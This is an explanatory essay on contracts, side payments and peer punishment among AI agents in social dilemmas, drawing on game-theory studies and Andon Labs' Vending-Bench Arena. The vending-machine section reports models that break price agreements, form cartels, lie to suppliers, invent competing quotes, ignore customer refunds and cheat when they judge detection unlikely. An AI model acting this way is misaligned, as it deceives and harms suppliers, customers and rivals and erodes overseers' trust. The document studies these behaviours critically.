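Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let game-playing agents make such contracts themselves. The agents play a Markov game, which has many steps and where the next situation depends only on the current one and the agents' actions. Before play, one agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward each agent pays or receives for particular actions in particular situations, with all payments adding up to zero. The contract applies during play if all the other agents accept it; otherwise, they play the original game.

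An agent under contract may still choose any action, but it cannot avoid the payment. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the conference version of the work by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, makes this payment automatic.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, in games where every agent sees the full situation and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the largest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that no agent gains by abandoning at any stage. CoopEval's theorem is weaker because it shows that contracts make cooperation possible but does not rule out universal defection.

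The exchange of translations and illustrations shows why the theorem holds. Without a contract, A and B each get 1, so B will accept any contract that leaves it with slightly more than 1. If A proposes the contract, it keeps the rest. A would get almost 2 if the contract led to a total of 3, and almost 3 if it led both to cooperate, which produces a total of 4. A selfish proposer therefore wants the total to be as large as possible. For example, A could propose that B pay it 0.9 when both cooperate and that a lone defector pay its victim 3. Both would then cooperate, and A would end with 2.9 and B with 1.1.

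The proposer takes nearly all the gain. The theorem fails if several agents can propose contracts, and it assumes that an agent can pay any penalty the contract sets.

Haupt and colleagues tested the idea on single-move games and on longer ones that simulate traffic, pollution management and the use of a common resource. The prisoner's dilemma in the conference version has the same payoffs as the exchange of translations and illustrations, and agents could propose any transfer from 0 to 2. Learning to use contracts is harder than the theorem implies, because an agent that explores at random may rarely see a good contract followed by good play. Haupt and colleagues therefore borrowed from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains under many rewards, since each possible contract amounts to a different reward.

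Contracts raised the agents' total reward, but each agent was trained for only one game at a time and could not read a contract in ordinary language or bargain over its wording.

### Language models as contracting parties

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave contracts of the same form to GPT-4 agents with no special training for the games. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose the size of the payment. The agents then voted on the proposal, and a program moved the money at the end of the round. The paper describes a unanimous vote as necessary for acceptance, but its sample instructions for the public goods game require only a majority.

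The most complex of the three games was Harvest, in which four agents move around a grid and eat apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are close by, so agents that eat every apple in an area leave fewer for everyone later. Under the contract, an agent paid the other agents whenever it ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts | Change |
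|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 | +200% |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 | +40% |
| Harvest | 10.3 | 13.7 | +33% |

In Harvest, contracts made the apples last for 18 rounds on average instead of 13. In the public goods game, the agents contributed fully in 80 percent of runs. In one run, an agent refused the contract and contributed nothing, and the others followed until they had all abandoned contracts. These figures come from ten runs of each of the simpler games and five of each version of Harvest.

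Yan and colleagues also let agents in Harvest choose their contracting partners and how long a contract would last. The agents did worse with this freedom, even though Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare, including when agents see only part of the situation. The proof assumes that agents find the best available contract, but GPT-4 agents lost track as the number of choices grew.

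The newer models in CoopEval drafted contracts well in some games and badly in others. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposal, if adopted, would have made cooperating a player's best choice, or tied for best, whatever the other players did. Proposals passed this test 94 percent of the time in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's proposals passed 83 percent of the time and the other models' only 50 to 67 percent. However, a group needs only one good proposal, provided its members recognise and sign it.

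In both experiments the agents could defect after signing, but they could not avoid paying the penalty. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a breach earns 30 but incurs a penalty of 15, leaving 15, while compliance earns 20. The experiments therefore tested whether models understand an unavoidable penalty, not whether they would honour a contract they could break unpunished.

### Why everyone has to accept

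The requirement that all parties accept matters, even though few agents would turn down an offer of money. Jackson and Wilkie studied what happens without it in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version published in 2005). In their model, each player makes binding promises to pay others specified amounts if certain actions are played, and everyone sees these promises before playing. The outcome can still be inefficient, even though bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows everything relevant.

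One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma about a public good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each ends with 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the contributor ends with −1 and the other player with 4. If neither does, both get 0.

Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Withholding against a contributor then yields 4 − 2 = 2, the same as contributing, so neither gains by abandoning joint contribution. A can still do better by changing its promise. It can cancel B's offer by promising to pay 2 back whenever A contributes, and also promise B 1.1 for contributing alone. A then does better by withholding, whatever B does. B expects this and contributes, because contributing gives it 0.1 and withholding gives it 0. A ends with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total payoff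 falls from 4 to 3.

A and B can each use this manoeuvre against any promise the other makes. Each would need almost 3 to give it up, but they have only 4 to share, so no fixed pair of promises can keep both contributing.

Tewolde and colleagues summarise the finding as a failure of one-sided promises in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether such promises fail depends on the payoffs. In the exchange of translations and illustrations, the same manoeuvre would leave A with 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so one-sided promises might be enough.

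A contract that both players must accept changes what a selfish player wants. In the public goods example, A can propose that both contribute and that B pays A 1.9, with a heavy penalty for withholding. B would end with 0.1, as before, but A would get 3.9. A could not secure this payment with a one-sided promise, because A can promise only its own money.

A promise can even make an efficient game worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. The best total comes when A swerves and B goes straight, which gives A 1 and B 2. But A can promise to pay B 20 if this happens. Swerving then becomes so expensive for A that it will go straight whatever B does, so B has to swerve. A gets 2, B gets 0, and A never pays the 20. The promise works as a threat, and B would vote against it if it could.

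Geffner and colleagues first consider such a vote. After the promises are made, any player can cancel all of them and return everyone to the original game. They show how this protects a player in a game where each player either stays or switches. If both stay, each gets 0. If both switch, A gains 10 and B loses 3. If only one switches, both lose 2. When promises are one-sided, A needs to pay B only about 1 for switching, because B would lose 2 by staying while A switches. B then ends at about −2, worse off than without any promises. With a vote, B can insist on more than 0. If A promises 6, for example, A ends with 4 and B with 3.

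A right to cancel binding promises may be unrealistic, so Geffner and colleagues instead let each player promise only a limited amount per round, with the promises continuing only while everyone agrees. In the example, A promises 1 in each of six rounds. If either player departs from the plan, they stop making promises and both stay, which gives each of them 0. Switching alone costs a player 2, so a single promise of at most 1 cannot make it worthwhile, and the threat to stay remains credible throughout.

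Geffner and colleagues prove that this method works for any finite game with an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. Players can reach the largest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves each of them better off than in that equilibrium. The researchers do not test the method on AI agents, and they acknowledge that players may fail to find the strategies that achieve this or may disagree about the division. They suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gain, if players reach no agreement.

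### Proving a breach and collecting the payment

Now suppose the victim can prove a breach only a quarter of the time. The deterrence condition then requires t to exceed 4, but a lone defector has only the 3 it just gained. Even if the victim takes all 3 whenever it has proof, the defector keeps 2.25 on average, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

A deposit supplies the missing money. If the victim can still seize the defector's proceeds, a deposit of slightly more than 1 is enough. If the defector has already passed them to its deployer, the deposit alone must exceed 4. The victim might sue the deployer instead, if the law binds deployers to contracts their agents sign.

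Deposits are expensive relative to what they protect. The contract raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so it is worth signing only if locking up 4 for the length of the exchange costs less than 1. Agents must also not pledge the same deposit twice, because an agent that pledged one deposit of 4 to ten partners could cheat all ten and lose only 4. Clearing houses, which stand between the traders in some financial markets, collect deposits of this kind, called margin.

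Paying the deposit to the victim gives agents a reason to make false accusations. If a false claim against a cooperator succeeds one time in ten, t must exceed 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 6.7. In Geffner and colleagues' model, players can commit to destroying money instead of handing it over. If the deposit were destroyed after a breach, an accuser would gain nothing by lying, but a real victim would receive no compensation.

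In escrow, a third party holds money or goods until both sides have performed. In the exchange of translations and illustrations, both agents could send their work to an escrow service that releases it only if both pieces are acceptable. An agent that sends filler would then keep its budget of 1 but receive nothing, so defecting on a cooperator would yield 1 instead of 3. However, escrow does not repay the cooperator for its wasted effort, so it still ends with 0. An agent would now do best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, but would still do best to defect if it expects defection. A deposit of slightly more than 1, payable to the victim, would make cooperation dominant again, provided that the service always recognised filler.

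A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold deposits and pay them out according to its code, which removes the risk that an escrow holder will keep the money or refuse to pay. Smart contracts work best when the ledger itself records whether an agent performed, as it does when the obligation is to transfer a digital asset. The ledger does not record whether a translation is good, so somebody has to report that. The smart contract does not make such a breach easier to prove, and a false report triggers the payment just as a true one would.

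Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions such as bonding agents, which guarantee performance, and binding third-party adjudication to arise where private promises fail. These institutions need evidence of a breach. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, model a party that must both write the contract and create the means of proving a breach. For the publishers, this could mean agreeing beforehand on a test translation and an independent reviewer. A better test raises the chance of proving a breach, so the agents need a smaller deposit. Raising that chance from a quarter to a half lowers the deposit from 4 to 2.

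### Terms that omit a contingency

A breach is provable only if the contract forbids what the agent did. If the publishers' contract penalises an agent only for delivering no file by Friday, the agent can submit 2,000 words of nonsense on time and owe nothing. An agent could also exploit the cutoff in Yan and colleagues' Harvest contract, which doesn't penalise eating an apple with exactly four others nearby.

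*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out that agents contracting over joint actions may have to specify terms for every combination of actions in every situation. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 9,765,625 combinations in a single situation. One response is to search for good contracts automatically. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for feasible and effective contracts, learning from those it has already tried. The method improved coordination and total reward in simulated social dilemmas, but a search can only test contracts in situations that the simulation includes.

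AI agents may make drafting much cheaper, but Corrao and colleagues' results suggest that contracts would still have gaps. They distinguish the cost of foreseeing contingencies and writing precise terms from the later cost of proving a breach. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* explains that even a tiny drafting cost can make an incomplete contract the best choice, however much is at stake. The cost of proving a breach, however large, does not have this effect.

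Human contracts are incomplete as well, and people rely on law and custom to fill the gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need something like the human ability to find a contract's implied terms in these outside sources. Frydlinger and Hart (2019), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, propose writing widely accepted norms, such as fairness and integrity, into contracts as guiding principles. Their proposal relies on most people already being inclined to follow such norms. The agents in CoopEval mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so a clause about integrity would probably restrain them only if somebody penalised violations.

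### Who gets the gains and who bears the losses

Acceptance guarantees only that each party expects to do no worse than without the contract. In the earlier example, A proposed terms that gave A 2.9 and B 1.1, and B still had reason to sign. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) simulates one party setting the terms for several learning agents. A greedy setter left the agents with barely more than their costs, while a setter that also valued fairness gave them equal outcomes without reducing overall performance. A marketplace could therefore limit the terms its users propose without necessarily making trade less productive, but a setter that profits from unequal terms has no reason to adopt such limits voluntarily.

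Being able to refuse a contract may not protect an agent that misjudges it. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, on the scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. An agent can exceed 1 only at the others' expense, by collecting payments from them or by defecting while they cooperate. Claude averaged 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is already an equilibrium and players need only coordinate on it. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen, possibly because the extra terms confused them. An operator could offer such agents a few standard contracts to choose from, which would fit Yan and colleagues' finding that simpler contracts worked better.

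People and agents outside a contract have no vote on it. In one version of Harvest, Yan and colleagues let only half the agents make contracts. Those agents earned 28.6 percent more than the rest, who responded by harvesting more aggressively, even when they knew how the contracts worked. The group as a whole earned only 15 percent more than it did without contracts, compared with 33 percent more when every agent could make them.

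Jackson and Wilkie cite an older result by the economists Aghion and Bolton, in which an established seller and its customer sign a contract that keeps a new competitor out. For example, the customer might have to pay the seller if it buys elsewhere. Both the seller and the customer can gain from the contract even when the competitor would have served the customer at lower cost.

A side payment of 2 would also keep two sellers from undercutting an agreed high price. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so a conventional cartel cannot sue a member that charges less. A smart contract that held the sellers' deposits and could read their prices would collect the payment without a court.

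## Agreements nobody enforces in the vending-machine simulation

Without a court or a smart contract, a cartel depends on its members' promises. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI models run businesses, has seen many such promises fail in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which rival models run vending machines at the same location for a year. The agents may make any agreement they like, but nobody enforces it.

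### How the simulation works

The arena adds competition to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine without rivals. The model starts with $500, searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email and pays $2 a day for its location. Its sales depend on its prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to trick it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the model's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

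In the arena, agents can also email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. They know their rivals are AI systems. Human pseudonyms hide which models the rivals are, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported in July 2026. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so even a tiny price cut can win most sales.

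### The games of July 2026

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Early on, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then sold it for $2.14, according to the news article *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*. The drink cost the agents $1.50, according to Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a Bulgarian commentary. Opus sold nothing that day and matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine and disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

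An invented example shows why breaking a price agreement to charge one cent less was profitable. Suppose that customers buy 30 drinks a day and divide evenly among the three machines when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent sells 10 drinks at a profit of $0.65 each and makes $6.50. If only one agent lowers its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 drinks at a profit of $0.64 each and makes $19.20, so it gains $12.70 by defecting.

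The defector's later losses depend on how its rivals respond. If they match its price the next day, each agent makes $6.40 a day, only 10 cents less than under the agreement, and the defector would take 127 such days to lose what it gained. If the rivals sell at cost instead, the defector makes no profit and loses its gain in two days. But selling at cost wipes out the rivals' profits too, so they may prefer to match the price or propose a new truce, which any agent could also break.

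Across all the games, Opus broke eleven agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus never meant to keep some of them. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) describes an email in which Opus proposed ending a price war while it planned further price cuts on its most profitable products. In another game, Opus promised Kimi that a pact would last all year, secretly broke it after 12 days and waited a week before admitting it.

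Opus had at first refused to collude, on ethical grounds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. Opus also suggested that the agents divide the market by product, and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. However, the effect on customers could be much the same, because each product would have only one seller.

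Opus backed one of its schemes with a financial incentive. It became a wholesaler to its rivals and offered discounts to those that kept to the retail prices it wanted. Opus could withdraw the discount from any buyer that undercut those prices, so the arrangement worked like a contract with a side payment, except that Opus enforced it itself. Sol refused the offer and repeatedly reported it to management.

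### Who gained and who lost

When Sol undercut the price floor, its rivals lost sales and customers paid less. A one-cent saving hardly matters to a customer, but a longer price war could remove most of the 65-cent margin. Breaking these agreements was defection, but it mostly helped the public. Some of Opus's truces may be an exception. *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Opus proposed them in order to break them at once and drain its rivals' cash. If a rival had gone bankrupt, the remaining sellers might have found it easier to raise prices.

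The lies to suppliers did cause harm. Miranda recounts that Opus falsely told one supplier it had physically opened a delivery and found the wrong goods inside, and the supplier sent 72 units free of charge. Opus also invented cheaper offers from competing wholesalers to bring prices down. An invented offer takes money from the supplier, though some of it may reach customers through lower retail prices. If the practice spreads, suppliers will also have less reason to believe honest buyers.

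Ignoring refund requests hurt customers directly. TechRepublic reports that Opus paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus reasoned that ignoring the emails had no clear penalty and would save money and tokens, the units of text a model processes.

Sol still won in the arena, and Opus, which broke the most agreements, came second. Sol finished with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi, according to TechFeed. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or roughly 1.5 percent of its final balance. Opus's record balance of $11,182 comes from the version without rivals, where it had no one to make price agreements with. Several news reports, including TechRepublic's, give the impression that Opus won the contest with that balance by deceit.

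### Complaints to management

Agents in the arena could complain to a "management" address. Every message received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Management never acted, but Opus's rivals still spent half the simulation writing to it to demand enforcement, fines or disqualification. Their complaints could make defection more visible, but defecting still carried no penalty.

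A complaint channel that never leads to action may still deter an agent that does not know this. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, once decided against colluding because it was "risky and probably against the rules". On another occasion, it considered whether a rival could report it for price fixing, concluded that the rules did not forbid price fixing, joined the cartel and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 percent. Andon Labs observes that when this model declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be motivated more by fear of the consequences than by ethical objections. Such an agent would probably lose its caution once it noticed that complaints had no effect.

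If management had acted on complaints, it could still have done harm by upholding the wrong ones. Punishing every broken agreement would have helped the agents keep drink prices at $2.15 or more. Management could have protected the people the agents cheated by enforcing refunds and penalising false claims to suppliers. A complaint channel therefore needs rules about which promises to protect, and someone to carry out the penalties.

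### Training as a safeguard

Developers can also try to prevent misconduct through training. Andon Labs' 2026 tests of successive models show how much conduct changed from one version to the next.

| Model | Price fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed cartels | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Formed cartels | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Joined cartels in one test, refused in a later one | None found |
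| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started cartels | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor and broke it | None found |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Yes |

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that charged $3 for water and had steered its rivals to expensive suppliers. Opus 4.7 behaved similarly, inventing supplier quotes and paying none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid every refund, yet it earned more than Opus 4.7 in the arena. When each model played alone, Opus 4.7 averaged more, with $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

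Anthropic's explanation, that training against hostile agents had encouraged dishonesty, comes from the system card for Opus 4.8, the test report the company published with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic had given Opus 4.7 this training, which also covered business skills, but left it out of Opus 4.8.

Accounts differ on how well this worked. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs found no lies or attempts to control rivals, but it found some price fixing, less than with earlier models. It quotes messages in which Opus 4.8 threatened a price war against an agent that had left the cartel, and reasoning that described the collusion as having "held perfectly". Anthropic's statement therefore holds for the lies and the refunds but not for the cartels.

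The change also had a drawback. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership" scheme. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to greater susceptibility to scams and poorer negotiation. Mowshowitz suspects that the same omission made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. An agent that is easy to cheat is a poor safeguard against defection because others gain more by defecting against it.

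However, the missing training may not explain the whole drop in earnings. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs had it reason less before each step. The company hypothesises that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and forgot more. The two versions may also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one training component.

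The improvement did not last. Less than two weeks after reporting on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs published *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which describes how Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, yet it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, while GPT-5.5 always refused them.

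In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that it also tried to coordinate prices more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

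In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others can detect an act than on how much damage it does. If so, training has the same weakness as other forms of enforcement, because a developer can penalise only the misconduct it notices, and quiet collusion is harder to notice than fraud.

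In July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed reported. The arena games in which Opus 5 broke eleven agreements became public within days. A model can evidently do well on a developer's general tests and still deceive often when competing for money.

Andon Labs published the next results in September, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, and the other two models did not collude either. However, all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

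In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier refused to lower the price. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. In its notes, xAI's Grok 4.7 set a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It also lied to its rivals and refused most refunds.

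GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and still won three of the four arena games that month. But lying was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, has the highest average in the version without rivals, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 there, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235.

### How far the results apply

Andon Labs usually reports four to six arena games per group of models. That is enough to show that a model is capable of some misconduct, but not to measure how often it would occur. The opponents also change between tests. A cartel needs at least two willing members, so a model may collude less because its rivals refuse. The three models tested in September played only against one another, and none of them colluded.

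A further objection is that the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5, for instance, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. Mowshowitz compares the test to Diplomacy, a board game in which players routinely lie to their allies, and writes that he would maximise profits too. But Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game that involves deception. Vending-Bench instructs the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its final balance, which makes its misconduct harder to interpret. Still, a human manager given the same instruction would not normally take it as permission to defraud suppliers.

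In response to the objection, a co-founder of Andon Labs said it is less clear whether models can tell a simulation from reality, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). This does not show that the models would behave the same way in a real shop, and their own reasoning shows that they often recognise the test. It does point to a risk, because an agent that allows itself to cheat whenever it believes nobody is real will cheat real people if that belief is mistaken.

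The simulation also leaves out much that restrains human sellers. No court can punish a cartel or a fraud. A model that cheats in one game starts the next under a pseudonym, with no record of the cheating. The agents know when the year will end, so threats to retaliate deter less as that date approaches. The end date cannot explain every broken agreement, since Opus 5 abandoned its year-long pact with Kimi after 12 days.

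An explicit rule against deception might change the results considerably. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models manage other AI models. In that test, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Running the arena once with a similar instruction and once with managers who fined offenders would help show how much of the misconduct came from the models and how much from a game in which only money counted.

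## Agents that punish or report one another

An operator that does not want to judge every dispute can leave enforcement to the agents, since they see much of one another's conduct and those that lose from defection have a reason to stop it. But they need the means to stop it, and someone has to supply the resources that enforcement uses. A 2025 experiment let agents pay to punish one another. In a 2026 study, agents noticed and reported cheating but could not penalise anyone.

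### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly among the group's members. In a group of N members, an agent that contributed c tokens ended this stage with

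(20 − c) + 1.6 × (the group's total contributions) / N

With all seven agents in one group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

Every agent then had another 20 tokens. Members of the sanction-free group kept theirs, while members of the sanctioning group saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all seven contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

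The instructions explained these rules but set no goal, whereas CoopEval told its agents to maximise their own points. The agents could not talk to one another. Their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular agent in a later round.

The design comes from *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), an experiment in which 84 people played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories and gives the original figures for comparison. In the original experiment, 37 percent of participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round and 93 percent in the last. By then its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens,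 compared with 3.2 in the sanction-free group.

Punishment initially left members of the sanctioning group with lower earnings than the others. Before the fifth round, they earned 36.7 tokens a round, compared with 42.6 for the others. After it, they earned 47.1, compared with 41.4 for the others. Lo Iacono and colleagues replicated the main results in five of seven laboratories, but in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning group contributed more without earning significantly more in the last round.

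### What the agents did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four models that answer directly and five configurations of models that reason first.

| Players | Reasons first | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | – | 18.3 | 93% (last round) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
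| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

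All four direct-answer models became more cooperative over time, and none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer. With o1-mini, cooperation declined until contributions reached zero and agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens, whatever the others did. Agents using o1-preview or high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection. Each of these two configurations had only one run because of the expense, while the others had five.

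The gap between the two types of model resembles the one Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o and o1. The free-riding is more striking here because nobody had told the agents to pursue their own payoff. Of o1-mini's explanations for its contributions, 28 percent involved free-riding on the others, compared with 0.1 percent for the cooperative models.

Whether the power to punish produced the cooperation is much less clear. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that models that joined the sanctioning group more often tended to earn more. But a cooperative model may both join that group and contribute, without either causing the other. GPT-4o-mini joined it in only 59 percent of cases and still never free-rode. If the threat of punishment had kept Llama cooperative, weakening that threat should have lowered its contributions. In further tests, Llama still contributed 18.8 on average when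 a punishment token took only 1 from its target instead of 3, and 18.5 when a token cost the punisher 3, although each of these tests was a single run.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares public goods games with and without punishment, and reports that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. The agents tended to punish those that had contributed more, and the use of "fee" or "deduction" to describe the sanction did not explain this. Penalizing contributors gives agents a reason to contribute less.

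People's behaviour also changes over the rounds in ways that models do not reproduce. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people's contributions at the end of the game. The 2006 experiment depended on such change to succeed, since people paid to punish at first and profited later.

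### Who pays to punish

Suppose all seven agents are in the sanctioning group. Six contribute 20 tokens each and one contributes nothing. The pot then pays every agent 120 × 1.6/7, or about 27.4 tokens. The free rider also keeps its own 20, so it has 47.4, which is 15.4 more than the 32 it would have had if it had contributed. Six punishment tokens take away 18, which makes free-riding unprofitable.

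If the free rider responds by contributing in every later round, each of the other six agents receives 4.6 more tokens per round. An agent that paid for all six punishment tokens itself would recover the cost after two rounds, but the other five would receive the same gain without paying. Each of the six therefore prefers that another agent do the punishing, and if they all wait, each loses 4.6 tokens every round. Economists call leaving the cost of punishing to others second-order free-riding.

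If the six split the cost of punishment, each pays only one token, but any of them can still save that token by leaving the punishment to the others. The other five tokens would then take only 15 from the free rider, slightly less than it gained. In the last round, punishment cannot change anyone's later behaviour, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will not pay for it.

Most people left punishment to others too. Lo Iacono and colleagues report that about 22 percent of high contributors punished in the 2006 experiment, and between 16 and 30 percent did in the laboratories that repeated it. That minority was enough to raise contributions, because people who were punished tended to contribute more in the next round.

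The models mostly gave rewards, which avoid destroying tokens but are an inefficient way to deter free riding. To cancel a gain of 15.4, the group would have to give every contributor more than 15 tokens in every round and withhold them from free riders, whereas punishment uses no tokens in a round where everyone contributes. Rewards also have a second-order problem, since an agent can collect them from others and keep its own 20 tokens.

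When agents did punish, the group often lost more than it gained. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a mathematical study, notes that peer punishment destroys value twice, because the punisher and the target both lose and nobody receives what they lost. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in all. GPT-4o-mini agents should have earned about 48.9 tokens a round from their contributions alone, but they earned 41.4. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for nearly all of the difference. In its single run, o3-mini at high effort earned 37.0, less than the 40 that agents get when nobody contributes or punishes.

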